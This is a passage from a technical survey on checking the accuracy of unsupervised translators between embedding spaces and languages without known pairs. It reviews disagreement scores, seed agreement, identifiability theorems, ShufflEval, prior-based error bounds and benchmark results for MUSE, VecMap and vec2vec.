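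A simple case contradicts the theorem as stated. Suppose both spaces are the same evenly filled disc, the true translator leaves every point in place, and the only available translator rotates the disc by 30 degrees. The rotated disc coincides with the target, so the distance between the distributions is zero. The disagreement is also zero, because there is no other translator. The theorem then implies zero error, but every point except the centre is in the wrong place.

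The argument wrongly assumes that the gradient of a discriminator can approximate any difference between the two maps. The displacements caused by a rotation circulate around the centre, and no gradient does this. Separately trained embedding spaces often differ by a rotation, so this exception matters for them. The original assumption is still necessary, and a user can't test it without known pairs or some other information about the true translator.

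### How well disagreement tracked the true error

Benaim and colleagues tested their method on five image datasets with known pairs, using the pairs only for evaluation. They tried it with two existing translation methods. DiscoGAN, like CycleGAN, uses discriminators and a cycle loss. DistanceGAN works in one direction and is trained to keep the distances between outputs correlated with those between inputs.

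The table gives Pearson correlations with the true error over the epochs of DiscoGAN training. A Pearson correlation is 1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line.

| Translation | Disagreement | Round trip from source | Round trip from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoes to edge drawings | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Handbags to edge drawings | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Street scenes to labels | 0.94 | −0.26 | 0.80 |
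| Building facades to labels | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Aerial photographs to maps | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

Disagreement tracked translation error better than both round-trip losses on four of the five datasets. The adversarial losses, which measure how well a translator's outputs fit in with real images, had correlations with error ranging from −0.81 to 0.66, so they were a poor guide to it.

With DistanceGAN, the correlation between disagreement and error across training epochs was at least 0.93 on three datasets, but 0.59 on street scenes and 0.48 on facades. Across networks of different depths, the correlation was between 0.84 and 1.00 for the two methods, though these figures come from only a few depths per dataset. Across individual images, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.98. The results for depths and images are more informative than those for epochs, because error and disagreement can both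 fall during training without being closely linked.

Benaim and colleagues say the results on facades are weaker because several translations are valid. G₂ can then find a different valid translation, so the disagreement is large even if G₁ is right. The same would happen with an ambiguous word such as *prima*.

Galanti and colleagues suggest making G₁ and G₂ share their first layers, so that both are more likely to learn the same valid translation. They show sample images that improve as the disagreement falls, but don't report correlations between disagreement and true error.

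This is good evidence for using disagreement to select image translators, but the evidence for certification is weaker. Galanti and colleagues report that the estimates were close to the true errors in their tests, all of which were on images. Someone would need to repeat the tests on embedding spaces with known pairs before relying on a threshold there.

### Agreement across seeds

A simpler check is to train the same method from several seeds and count how often the resulting translators map an embedding to the same target. This requires no pairs and no change to the training objective.

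Low agreement puts a ceiling on accuracy. If two translators choose different targets for an item with one correct counterpart, at most one of them is right. If they agree on a share a of items, their average accuracy is therefore at most

a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2

Two translators that agree on 60% of items have an average accuracy of at most 80%. But high agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since two translators can agree on every item and be wrong about all of them.

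Agreement can still help identify working runs. Unrelated wrong maps should rarely choose the same text out of 8,192, so two runs that agree on most texts have probably found the same solution. But two collapsed translators that both return the mean target vector for every input also agree perfectly, so a user should also check how many different targets each translator chooses.

Comparing seeds is a weaker test than searching for G₂ because training can favor one map over another. In the three-word example, if each seed were equally likely to keep or flip the numbers, five seeds would all agree only about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). But if training always starts close to the map that keeps the numbers, every seed may end there, whether or not that map is correct, while a search for G₂ could still find the flip.

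Translators trained from different seeds can also share smaller errors. Dar's mini-vec2vec runs reached nearly identical cosines after nearest-neighbour refinement, yet the cluster-based step that followed raised the average in 16 of the 20 translation directions. The similar scores did not show that the maps could be improved.

Two translators can also get equal scores when their maps differ. For example, their translations of the same text can each have a cosine of 0.5 with the true vector, which is an angle of 60 degrees, and be up to 120 degrees from each other. Comparing the translators' outputs directly shows whether they agree.

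### When unpaired translation has a unique solution

If the data allow several very different solutions, a thorough search for G₂ should find a large disagreement. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, study CycleGAN translators that match both distributions exactly and pass every round trip. They prove that any such translator can be obtained from any other by rearranging the source items before translating them, in a way that leaves their distribution unchanged. Flipping the line in the three-word example is one such rearrangement.

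Rearrangements that leave the distribution unchanged exist whenever two items are equally frequent or part of the distribution is continuous. For example, any two words can swap places in a list of word vectors that counts each word once. A flexible enough translator therefore never has a unique solution without some further restriction or information.

*Optimal Unsupervised Domain Translation* (2019) adds a preference for translators that move items as little as possible. For continuous distributions and a strictly convex cost, such as squared distance, exactly one pair of forward and backward maps has the lowest cost, but that pair can still be wrong. If the Italian model in the three-word example places its words for *hot* and *cold* at −1 and 1, the lowest-cost map leaves every number unchanged and mistranslates both words. The method therefore works with representations in which similar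 items are already close together, which separately trained embedding spaces do not provide.

Labels can also remove the ambiguity. In *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, Shrestha and Fu (2025) describe a theorem from their earlier work about a single translator that must match several labelled groups at once, such as photographs of men to cartoons of men and photographs of women to cartoons of women. Only one translator can do this if, for any two separate regions of the source space, at least one group has a different share of its items in one region than in the other.

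In the three-word example, we could divide both collections into summer and winter texts. *Cold* is presumably more common in the winter texts of both languages, so the flip would no longer match the two groups. But we would have to know which Italian texts are the winter ones, which is already information about how the collections correspond.

Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, prove that a single known pair can be enough to identify the correct translator. They require each input coordinate to affect only some output coordinates, in a pattern that distinguishes it from the other inputs. Among translators that match the target distribution, they look for the one with the fewest dependencies between input and output coordinates. Under further technical conditions, only a limited set of candidates remains, and a randomly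 chosen pair rules out all the wrong ones with probability 1. In the three-word example, knowing the translation of *hot* would be enough, but knowing that of *mild* would not.

They tested this by translating handwritten digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees. With one known pair, their translator had an average error of 0.20. Six methods that used no pairs had errors between 0.60 and 0.81, and an earlier method that used the digit label of every image had an error of 0.35. They used ten pairs for a harder task, turning edge drawings into rotated photographs of shoes. They say it needed more pairs because real images meet the conditions only approximately and the optimisation is imperfect.

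A typical rotation between embedding spaces doesn't meet the theorems' condition, because every output coordinate depends on every input coordinate. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, one known pair would fix where one vector maps, but any further rotation around that vector would still be possible. Ruling out all the wrong rotations in 768 dimensions would take 767 linearly independent pairs. Real embeddings are unevenly spread, which is why methods without pairs can work, but these theorems don't show how to check whether two particular spaces are uneven enough.

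## Testing whether translated messages make sense in order

In the three-word example, the positions of the vectors could not show whether a translator had swapped *hot* and *cold*, but connected messages sometimes can. Someone who reports that a cabin is cold may well light the stove next, which they probably wouldn't do if it were hot. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-Interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, turn this kind of evidence into a score called ShufflEval. They were interested in whales, for which no one can supply an English dictionary, but they tested the score on languages with known translations.

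### How ShufflEval works

The source text must come in segments, such as paragraphs or the turns of a conversation. The translator handles each segment separately, without seeing the others. A judge, usually a language model, then compares the translated segments in their original order with the same segments shuffled, and picks the version that reads more naturally. For a text T with k segments, the score is

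score(T) = (1/(k! − 1)) Σ_π J(T, T_π)

The sum covers every order π other than the original, and J is 1 if the judge prefers the original and 0 if it prefers the shuffled version. Six segments have 719 other orders, so Paradise and colleagues sample ten. They show each pair to the judge twice, with the positions swapped the second time, because some language models favour whichever text comes first. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

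This invented message has two segments, so there is only one other order.

| Translator | First segment | Second segment | More natural order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | It was cold in the cabin. | We lit the stove. | Original |
| Swaps *hot* and *cold* | It was hot in the cabin. | We lit the stove. | Reversed |
| Invents each segment | A thirsty crow found a pot. | Forest fires are increasing. | Neither |
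| Always gives the same output | Hello. | Hello. | Neither |
| Swaps *cabin* and *tent* | It was cold in the tent. | We lit the stove. | Original |

The score detects the swap of *hot* and *cold* because, after the swap, lighting the stove makes more sense as the cause of the heat. It also detects the constant translator, which can have a high mean cosine but gains nothing from the original order. It misses the swap of *cabin* and *tent*. A single message is weak evidence, so a user would average the score over many messages.

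### Why the translator must not see the whole text

Language models can produce fluent translations that have nothing to do with the source. Paradise and colleagues asked several models to translate a Wikipedia article in Santali, a language of India and neighbouring countries. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced an essay about wild animals, and GPT-4 produced a description of the Sarna religion. Only GPT-5 correctly described the article's subject, a disused railway line in Patna. A reader who doesn't know Santali would have little reason to prefer the correct translation over the other two.

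A judge that rates the English alone has the same problem. When a language model rated whole-article translations this way, it scored GPT-4o-mini higher than GPT-5 and gave at least 90 out of 100 to over 94% of the translations from both. But many of GPT-4o-mini's highly rated translations scored 0 when the researchers compared them with the English version of the article.

A model that sees the whole article can invent a coherent story, but a model that sees one paragraph at a time has no way to make its inventions fit together. Given the Santali paragraphs separately, GPT-5 wrote about the railway every time, while GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about forest fires, a nineteenth-century uprising, inequality, a council of elders, a thirsty crow, and a man who tricks a tiger.

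Checking whether the paragraphs make sense in order still misses some errors. When GPT-5 translated the whole article, it wrote that a railway minister took up the renewal of the line in 1962–63. When it translated the paragraph separately, it wrote that the minister had two new roads laid because of "the Naga movement". At least one of these translations is wrong, but with either one, the paragraph fits equally well after the one about the line's construction.

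Embedding translators such as vec2vec already translate each vector separately. To test a translator with ShufflEval, a user would need a way to turn the translated vectors into text. The source vectors would also need a known order, such as that of successive passages from one document, so the test wouldn't work on a list of separate words.

Asking the judge to compare two versions instead of rating one also seems important. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score Korean translations of English documents. Some documents came from a single translation system, and others mixed segments from several systems. The average scores were close (86.1 and 86.9 out of 100), and 14 automatic metrics did not penalise the mixed documents either. But when raters saw matching passages of both kinds and chose the one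 that read like a single translator's work, they picked the unmixed passage 87.3% of the time. The experiment tested consistency between segments rather than their order, so it supports ShufflEval's design only indirectly.

### How well it matched scores based on known translations

Paradise and colleagues had fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, translate the first six paragraphs of each of 100 Wikipedia articles. The articles were in ten languages with little online text, including Lao, Khmer, Sanskrit and Yakut, with ten articles per language.

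The judge was GPT-5, which distinguished the true paragraph order of the original English articles from a shuffled one 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test therefore depends on a strong judge, and even a perfect translator would score about 0.96 on such articles. For comparison, GPT-4 scored each translation from 0 to 100 against the English Wikipedia article.

They also had GPT-5 create ten artificial languages for imaginary aliens, with example texts and English translations. For this test, they used sentences as segments and could include 13 of the models. The table gives Pearson correlations between ShufflEval and the score based on known translations.

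| Scores averaged by | Wikipedia | Artificial languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The correlation was only 0.54 for individual article-translator pairs on Wikipedia, partly because both scores were noisy. ShufflEval used only ten shuffles per text, and the English articles were often not direct translations of the source articles. The score is therefore much better at ranking translators than at checking a single translated text.

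The evidence for certification is weaker. On Wikipedia, the translators' average ShufflEval scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.95, and their reference scores from about 30 to 70. On the artificial languages, translators with ShufflEval averages near 0.80 had reference scores of roughly 60 to 80. A translator scoring 0.80 could therefore be poor in one setting and fairly good in the other. The different segment lengths and the loosely matched Wikipedia articles may explain much of this gap, but a user without known translations could not correct for either.

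None of these translators had learned from unmatched data alone. For the artificial languages, the models received a long description of the grammar, vocabulary and culture. The experiments show that ShufflEval can rank language models as translators, but someone would need to repeat them with translators trained without pairs to find out whether it can rank those too.

A low score doesn't always mean a bad translation. Paradise and colleagues imagine cows that repeat "I'm here. Where are you?" A perfect translation of such calls would score close to 0.5, because their order hardly matters. Conversely, if every source segment began with a number, a translator that got only the numbers right could score perfectly. They point out that anyone who read the translations would notice this.

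### Ruling out translators with a prior

ShufflEval builds on an earlier theory of why a translator's mistakes might be detectable from its output alone. Goldwasser, Gruber and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, start from a prior, a probability distribution ρ over target texts that assigns higher probability to more plausible translations. A language model can supply this prior. For example, GPT-3 assigned "The calf nursed from its mother" over 1,000 times the probability of the same sentence with "father" in place of "mother".

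Given source messages x₁, …, x_m, their method picks the translator f that makes the translations most likely overall:

minimise Σᵢ log(1/ρ(f(xᵢ)))

A wrong translator may produce a plausible version of one message, but its translations must also be plausible when read together. In one example, a whale says it has just come back from the reef, and a translator renders *reef* as *ocean basin*. GPT-3 gave both versions about the same probability. When a second paragraph mentioned many sea turtles at the reef, the correct text became about 10,000 times more likely than the version with *ocean basin* in the first paragraph only. Using *ocean basin* in both paragraphs made the text about 1,000 times less likely than the correct one, presumably because sea turtles don't gather in deep ocean basins.

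Suppose a wrong translator turns more than a fraction γ of messages into texts to which the prior gives zero probability. The chance that it produces no such text in m random messages is less than (1 − γ)^m, which is at most e^(−γm). With N candidate translators, the chance that at least one this bad passes this test is therefore at most N·e^(−γm). For a million candidates and γ = 1%, about 1,850 messages reduce this chance to at most 1%.

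The argument requires several assumptions:

- The correct translator is among the candidates.
- Different source messages always have different translations. Without this condition, the method could translate everything as "Hello".
- The prior never gives a correct translation a probability of zero.
- The candidates are few enough, or simple enough, for the available messages to rule out the bad ones.

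The prior also has to suit the speaker. Under GPT-3, "I just ate a giant cheeseburger" was about 13 times more likely than "I just ate a giant squid". After the words "A sperm whale said:", the squid sentence became over 5,000 times more likely than the cheeseburger one. This helps if our expectations about whales are right, but the same prior could lead us to reject a correct translation if a whale says something we would never expect.

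### Error bounds in two simplified languages

Goldwasser and colleagues prove error bounds for two very simplified kinds of language. In one, the knowledge-graph model, every sentence states a relation between two things, such as "sharks eat salmon". A translator always replaces a given source word with the same target word. If the only English sentence that repeats an animal is "sharks eat sharks", and the only Welsh one is *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, then *siarc* probably means "shark". If *eog* appears with *siarc* in another sentence, it probably means "salmon".

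Let the source language have r words and the target language n words, and let p be the probability that a given ordered pair of words forms a true sentence. The agreement α is 1 if the two languages' facts match completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Given m source sentences, the share of wrong translations is, with high probability, at most a constant times

(log n)/(α²pr) + (1/α)·√((r log n)/m)

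More data shrinks only the second term. The first term falls as pr grows, where pr is roughly the number of facts about each source word. A richer language is therefore easier to translate in this model, because a wrong word has to fit more facts.

The common-nonsense model drops all sentence structure. A random share α of texts is nonsense in both languages, and the prior rules these texts out. With N candidate translators and |T| possible messages before the nonsense is removed, the error rate is at most

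(6/α) · max(1/m, 16/|T|) · ln(6N/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Take a million candidates, 10% nonsense, 100,000 observed messages and δ = 0.01. If the language has ten million possible messages, the bound is about 1.2%. If it has only 100,000, the bound is about 19%, and observing more messages would not lower it.

Simulations with artificial languages matched both results. They confirm the mathematics but don't show that real languages resemble the models. The bounds also don't account for computing time, and finding the best translator might take far too long.

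Paradise and colleagues apply similar reasoning to ShufflEval. They prove that, with enough recordings, the candidate translator with the best observed score will also score nearly as well as possible on new messages. They use this to argue that recordings can often replace experiments that play sounds to animals, at least while translations are still rough. But the guarantee covers only the ShufflEval score, so the translator with the best score may still be incorrect.

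### Translating signals that artificial agents invented

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) translated messages that artificial agents had developed among themselves. A sender sees a photograph and sends six symbols from a set of 64. A receiver uses them to pick the photograph out of ten. The agents start without a shared language, and training rewards them when the receiver picks correctly.

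The researchers varied the nine wrong photographs. If the target showed a giraffe, these could be other giraffes, other animals, random photographs, or photographs from nine different categories. For each version of the game, they trained a translator on the agents' messages and on English captions from the same photograph collection, without pairing the captions with the messages. The translator started from a language model pretrained on English and learned partly by back-translation.

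Each message describes one photograph, so there is no sequence to shuffle. Levy and colleagues instead compared each translation with the photograph's five known captions and used the best BLEU score. They also used CLIP to measure how similar each translation was to its photograph.

| Wrong photographs | Receiver's accuracy | BLEU | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category | 70.5% | 7.41 | 0.180 |
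| Same broader group | 77.4% | 6.08 | 0.176 |
| Random | 80.2% | 6.85 | 0.183 |
| Nine different categories | 78.4% | 9.21 | 0.191 |
| Untrained agents | 13.6% | 0.07 | 0.151 |

The large gap in BLEU between trained and untrained agents is good evidence that the translator found some structure in the messages. The same method scored 5.65 on Chinese captions, though it had much less Chinese text to learn from. But captions are formulaic, so a translation can gain BLEU points from phrases such as "a man on a" without describing the right scene. Real captions reached a CLIP similarity of 0.29, and even the best translations closed only about 29% of the gap between the untrained agents' score and that figure.

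The most varied messages came from the game with photographs from the same broader group, and their translations had the lowest BLEU score. This is at most indirect evidence against the prediction that richer languages are easier to translate, because the theory concerns how many facts or messages can expose a wrong translator, and varied messages may just describe details that captions leave out.

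Some mistakes were plausible English. One translation correctly mentioned a table with a laptop, but added a mouse where the caption had another monitor. In the Chinese test, two zebras on grassland became "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field." A prior over captions gives no basis for rejecting either sentence. Levy and colleagues suggest that future work could have the receiver evaluate messages after they are translated into English and back.

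### Swaps that leave every message plausible

Suppose a translator always swaps *left* and *right*. "Turn left at the mill. Ours is the second house on the left" becomes "Turn right at the mill. Ours is the second house on the right." The translated sentences make as much sense as the originals, both individually and in order.

Goldwasser and colleagues use this swap as an example of a plausible ambiguity, a wrong translator that rarely or never produces an implausible text. Their general error bound approaches the error of the worst translator that never produces an implausible text. If no message makes a swap implausible, more messages don't help.

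A single message can reveal that a translation has swapped left and right. "Most people write with their right hand" becomes false after the swap, so a good prior should give the swapped version a low probability. ShufflEval could still miss the error, because it compares a text only with the same sentences in another order, and both versions contain the false claim. A user with a good prior should therefore check how plausible the translations are, as well as whether their order matters.

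The common-nonsense model makes such swaps look easier to detect than they probably are. It places nonsense at random, so almost any wrong translator eventually produces some. *Left* and *right*, however, are hard to tell apart because plausible texts about them are nearly symmetrical. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their guarantee in a related model can fail if an adversary chooses the wrong translator after seeing which texts are plausible. Symmetries in real texts could have much the same effect without an adversary.

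A translator can have a low overall error rate and still make a serious mistake, such as swapping two words. If *left* and *right* appear in 2% of messages, swapping them adds at most 2 percentage points to the error rate, even though every left or right direction is wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who talk through an incorrect translator and both find the conversation natural. A translator's outputs could match the prior almost perfectly, and so allow accurate predictions of what comes next, but still be wrong about what the messages mean.

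## How well the scores track true accuracy

Papers that propose an internal score usually support it by reporting a correlation with accuracy. How useful this correlation is depends on what the researchers compared.

| What the researchers compare | What a user can do if the score tracks accuracy |
|---|---|
| Epochs of one training run | Decide when to stop training |
| Runs from different seeds | Keep the most accurate run |
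| Different methods | Choose a method |
| Different pairs of spaces | Judge whether a translator is accurate enough to rely on |
| Single terms | Decide which translations to trust |

A score can track accuracy well within a training run but poorly across runs. For example, a score might rise from 0.5 to 0.6 while an English–Italian translator's accuracy rises from 10% to 80%, and from 0.7 to 0.8 while an English–Thai translator's accuracy rises from 0% to 5%. Anyone who used the score to choose between the finished translators would pick the English–Thai one, which gets 95% of words wrong. Round-trip BLEU had a milder form of this problem, since its correlation with accuracy was 0.95 across epochs but 0.75 across hyperparameter settings.

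Most of the published evidence concerns selection, which means using a score to choose an epoch, a seed or a method. Certification requires a score that tracks accuracy across pairs of embedding spaces, or across individual terms if the user wants to rely on single translations.

### Choosing an epoch

Conneau and colleagues supported their mean-cosine score with a plot of one training run. In 2019, Fujinuma and colleagues tested this kind of score much more broadly, running MUSE from English to fifteen languages with ten seeds for each. After every epoch of adversarial training and refinement, they scored the current map on the 10,000 most frequent words, and they kept the map with the best score. They compared two scores using the same seeds, the mean cosine that MUSE normally uses and modularity, which measures how strongly the vectors cluster by language.

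The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent, both averaged over the ten seeds and for the most accurate seed. Finding the most accurate seed required a dictionary, so a user without one could not have picked it this way.

| English to | Mean cosine, average | Mean cosine, best seed | Modularity, average | Modularity, best seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 52.62 | 60.27 | 52.18 | 60.13 |
| German | 75.27 | 75.60 | 75.16 | 75.53 |
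| Spanish | 74.35 | 83.00 | 74.32 | 83.00 |
| Italian | 78.41 | 78.80 | 78.43 | 78.80 |
| Farsi | 27.79 | 33.40 | 27.77 | 33.40 |
| Hindi | 25.71 | 33.73 | 26.39 | 34.20 |
| Bengali | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Finnish | 4.71 | 47.07 | 4.71 | 47.07 |
| Hungarian | 52.55 | 54.27 | 52.35 | 54.73 |
| Japanese | 18.13 | 49.69 | 36.13 | 49.69 |
| Chinese | 5.01 | 37.20 | 10.75 | 37.20 |
| Korean | 16.98 | 20.68 | 17.34 | 22.53 |
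| Arabic | 15.43 | 33.33 | 15.71 | 33.67 |
| Indonesian | 67.69 | 68.40 | 67.82 | 68.40 |
| Vietnamese | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Modularity's advantage comes almost entirely from Japanese and Chinese. For each of the other thirteen languages, the two averages differ by less than 0.7 percentage points.

The mean cosine failed badly on Japanese. With modularity, the ten accuracies add up to 361.3 and none exceeds 49.69, so at least eight of the runs must have found a map that worked to some extent. With the mean cosine they add up to 181.3, which as few as four working runs could produce. Fujinuma and colleagues trace the difference to the refinement stage, where selecting by the mean cosine missed better maps that were found using modularity. This fits the earlier point that refinement nearly maximises the mean cosine. For Chinese, Hindi and Korean, modularity's gain came from choosing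 better maps during adversarial training.

For Finnish, changing the score made no difference. The average was 4.71% and the best run reached 47.07%, so one run worked and the other nine were close to zero. Neither rule selected a useful epoch in those nine runs, probably because they had none.

The choice of seed mattered much more than the choice between the two scores. Averaged over the fifteen languages, accuracy was 34.3% with the mean cosine and 35.9% with modularity, while the best seeds averaged about 45%. The experiment doesn't show how much choosing seeds by either score would have narrowed that gap, because Fujinuma and colleagues used the scores only to choose among epochs.

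No Vietnamese run worked. The best accuracy was 0.07%, or one word out of 1,500. A selection rule only compares candidates with one another, so it picks one even when all of them are wrong. Both rules picked a map in each of the ten Vietnamese runs, and a rule for choosing among seeds would have selected one of those maps as the best.

### Choosing a seed

Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2019), in *Comparing Unsupervised Word Translation Methods Step by Step*, tested whether good seeds can be identified by their mean cosine. They translated into English from six languages on which MUSE had performed poorly, ran it ten times for each language, and kept the run with the highest mean cosine. They counted a run as failed if its accuracy was below 2%.

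| To English from | Failed runs out of ten | Accuracy of the chosen run | Same method with VecMap's refinement | VecMap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 9 | 27.5% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Farsi | 3 | 40.9% | 41.5% | 40.2% |
| Finnish | 1 | 58.9% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| Latvian | 9 | 33.2% | 44.1% | 41.6% |
| Turkish | 2 | 60.6% | 62.8% | 60.6% |
| Vietnamese | 9 | 51.3% | 54.3% | 0.3% |

For all six languages, the run selected by mean cosine was as accurate as the best of the ten. This is the strongest evidence that mean cosine can select among seeds. Selection was fairly easy for Estonian, Latvian and Vietnamese, because only one run worked for each. (The paper's text reports six failures for Estonian and seven for Latvian, fewer than its table shows.) For Finnish, the selected run was the best of nine that worked, although their accuracies may have been very close.

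The discriminator's loss tracked accuracy poorly. Hartmann and colleagues gradually moved the map from an adversarial run along a straight line towards a Procrustes map fitted to a dictionary. Accuracy and mean cosine began to rise at once, but the discriminator's loss hardly changed until the map was very close to the Procrustes solution. These results suggest that an adversarial run can get stuck at a bad map because the loss hardly changes as the map improves, while the mean cosine still distinguishes that map from a better one.

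Hartmann and colleagues' results may also explain why Fujinuma and colleagues had so many failures. MUSE failed in one of ten Finnish runs with the original vectors, but in all ten when Hartmann and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1. Across the six languages, scaling raised the share of failed runs from under half to 90%. Fujinuma and colleagues had scaled their vectors the same way. The two papers used opposite translation directions, so the comparison is not exact, but the successful Vietnamese run, at 51.3%, suggests that the Vietnamese and English spaces had enough common structure to be aligned. Failing with all ten seeds is therefore weak evidence that two spaces cannot be aligned.

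Trying more seeds for the translator may not help if the problem lies in the embeddings. Marchisio, Duh and Koehn (2020), in *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?*, repeated a whole translation pipeline, including the training of the embeddings, ten or eleven times for each dataset. Two datasets gave split results:

- With French text from United Nations documents and English text from the web, five runs had accuracies below 0.1% and five had accuracies above 15%.
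- With Russian and English text from the web, five runs had accuracies below 0.3% and six had accuracies of 21% or more.

When Marchisio and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed and reran only VecMap, the results barely changed, so the randomness that mattered was in the embeddings. A user who has only two fixed sets of vectors can't retrain them. If those vectors are an unlucky pair, every run of the translator will probably fail, and agreement among the runs would not show that the translation is accurate.

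These experiments date from 2019 and 2020 and used word vectors, but newer methods for text embeddings can be unstable too. In 2025, Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec for ten epochs with each of 15 seeds, first between two related models and then between two unrelated ones. Between the related models, 14 seeds reached 80% top-1 accuracy and one reached 72%. Between the unrelated models, only three reached 80%. (The paper names E5 and GTE for both tests, so it's unclear which models the unrelated pair were.) At a success rate of three in 15, a user would need 14 seeds for a 95% chance of at least one working translator, and would then have to identify which one worked.

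Jha and colleagues say they kept the best of several starts for their main results, but they don't say how they chose it. The only result they report for individual seeds is top-1 accuracy, which requires known pairs. They also don't explain how they chose the hyperparameters, although their translator failed without that tuning. If they used known pairs for either choice, a user without pairs should expect worse results than the published ones.

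Some later methods, including those of Dar and of Narayanaswamy and colleagues, make such choices with an internal score. *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (2026) instead starts from 15 known pairs. How the researchers picked those pairs changed the results by at most 3 percentage points.

### Comparing methods

The correlations Fujinuma and colleagues report for modularity are mostly across different methods. For a fixed pair of languages, the Spearman correlation between modularity and classification accuracy was −0.81 for Spanish, −0.79 for Japanese and −0.78 for Italian, but only −0.52 for Danish. High modularity is therefore a fairly good sign that a method works badly.

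Modularity is less useful for choosing between good methods. MUSE and VecMap had almost identical average modularity, but MUSE was better at classifying documents and VecMap was better at translating words. In the search for Amharic disaster documents, the unrestricted linear map had the worst modularity of the five methods (0.628) but gave slightly better results than MUSE, which had the best modularity (0.475).

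The comparison also uses only the best of five runs for MUSE and for VecMap, and the paper doesn't give the criterion for "best". This selection probably removed many failed runs, which users most need to detect. Including them could make the correlation stronger or weaker.

Mean cosine has a similar limit. The five reduced versions of vec2vec all failed, with mean cosines to the true counterparts between 0.47 and 0.58, well below the complete version's. Among these five, a higher cosine went with a worse ranking of the true counterparts. The version with a cosine of 0.58 ranked them 4,197th on average out of 8,192, and the version with 0.47 ranked them 3,365th. Choosing the highest cosine among the five would have selected the worst translator by rank, though all five were close to guessing, so their order may mean little.

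### Comparing pairs of spaces

Jha and colleagues' results on medical records allow a rough test of whether cosine can show that a translator is accurate, since they cover 20 translation directions with one method and one set of 8,192 records. Across all 20, the Pearson correlation between top-1 accuracy and mean cosine to the true counterpart is about 0.49. It falls to −0.09 without the six directions between models built on the same earlier network, most of which have a high cosine and fairly high accuracy.

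For those 14, even the cosine to the true counterpart is practically useless for telling which translator is accurate, and the cosine to the nearest target is unlikely to do better.

Users need a reliable check because word translation without pairs can fail often. In *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019) tested VecMap, then the most robust method without pairs, on all 210 directions between 15 varied languages. They measured mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct word, which is 1 for a perfect translator. VecMap scored 0.01 or less in 87 of the 210 directions. They ran each direction five times, and a failure meant that all five runs scored close to zero, so no method of choosing among the runs could have helped.

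Every direction from Korean or Thai failed, as did ten of the 14 from Basque. Raising the cutoff for failure from 0.01 to 0.05 adds only seven directions, so few translators were borderline. This is encouraging for internal scores, which would only need to separate two distinct groups. But Vulić and colleagues identified the failures with dictionaries, so their counts don't show whether an internal score could have found them.

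Failure rates also depend heavily on the choice of languages. Marchisio and colleagues summarise another 2019 comparison, by Glavaš, Litschko and others, that counted a language pair as failed if every run scored below 0.05. MUSE failed on about 54% of pairs, Gromov–Wasserstein alignment failed on about 46%, and the non-adversarial method that relies on many restarts failed on about 21%. VecMap failed on none of them, but with the same cutoff it failed on 94 of the 210 directions that Vulić and colleagues tested. All of these figures describe methods from 2017 and 2018, so they are not failure rates for current translators of text embeddings.

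The kind of text behind the vectors matters as well as the language. In one test by Marchisio and colleagues, a French-to-English system scored 27.0 BLEU when the French and English text both came from United Nations documents, but 3.9 when the English text came from the web. For Russian to English, the score fell from 21.2 to 0.7. Someone who has only a database of vectors may not know what kind of text they came from, and so can't tell how far results from well-matched collections apply.

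These differences in failure rate affect how much a good score can be trusted. Suppose 90% of working translators get a good score, and so do 10% of failed ones. If half of all runs work, 90% of those with good scores work. If only one run in ten works, as for Finnish in the fifteen-language experiment, only half of those with good scores work. If no runs work, every good score comes from a failed run. A user without known pairs doesn't know how often runs work, and so can't tell how much to trust a good score.

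### What a few known pairs add

Vulić and colleagues also started the same refinement procedure from a small dictionary. With 500 or 1,000 known pairs, it beat the version without pairs in all 210 directions. The best variant, which kept only mutual nearest neighbours during refinement, never failed, even by the stricter cutoff of 0.05. From Korean to Turkish, for example, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.000 without pairs to 0.264 with 500. The version without pairs had an advantage in this comparison, because Vulić and colleagues tried three refinement procedures for it and reported whichever did best.

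Known pairs made the method much more reliable, but even with 5,000 of them, the best variant averaged only 0.302. The known pairs did not remove the differences between distant languages.

Ten randomly chosen word pairs, kept out of training, are enough to expose a complete failure. A translator that is right half the time would get all ten wrong only about once in 1,000 tests (0.5¹⁰), while the best Vietnamese run in the fifteen-language experiment would do so more than 99% of the time. This test would therefore reveal the Vietnamese failure much more convincingly than a comparison of internal scores. Distinguishing a translator that is 80% accurate from one that is 90% accurate would take a few hundred pairs.

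Known translation pairs usually exist for human languages. In their 2020 call for more rigor, Artetxe and colleagues cite PanLex, a project that had collected at least 20 words for each of 6,854 language varieties and at least 200 for each of 2,364. They also cite an earlier method that worked with as few as 25 pairs. They conclude that a lack of any known pairs is not a realistic reason to develop unpaired methods for human languages, though they still consider the research scientifically valuable. But no public dictionary covers a database of vectors from an unknown model.

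### Hidden supervision

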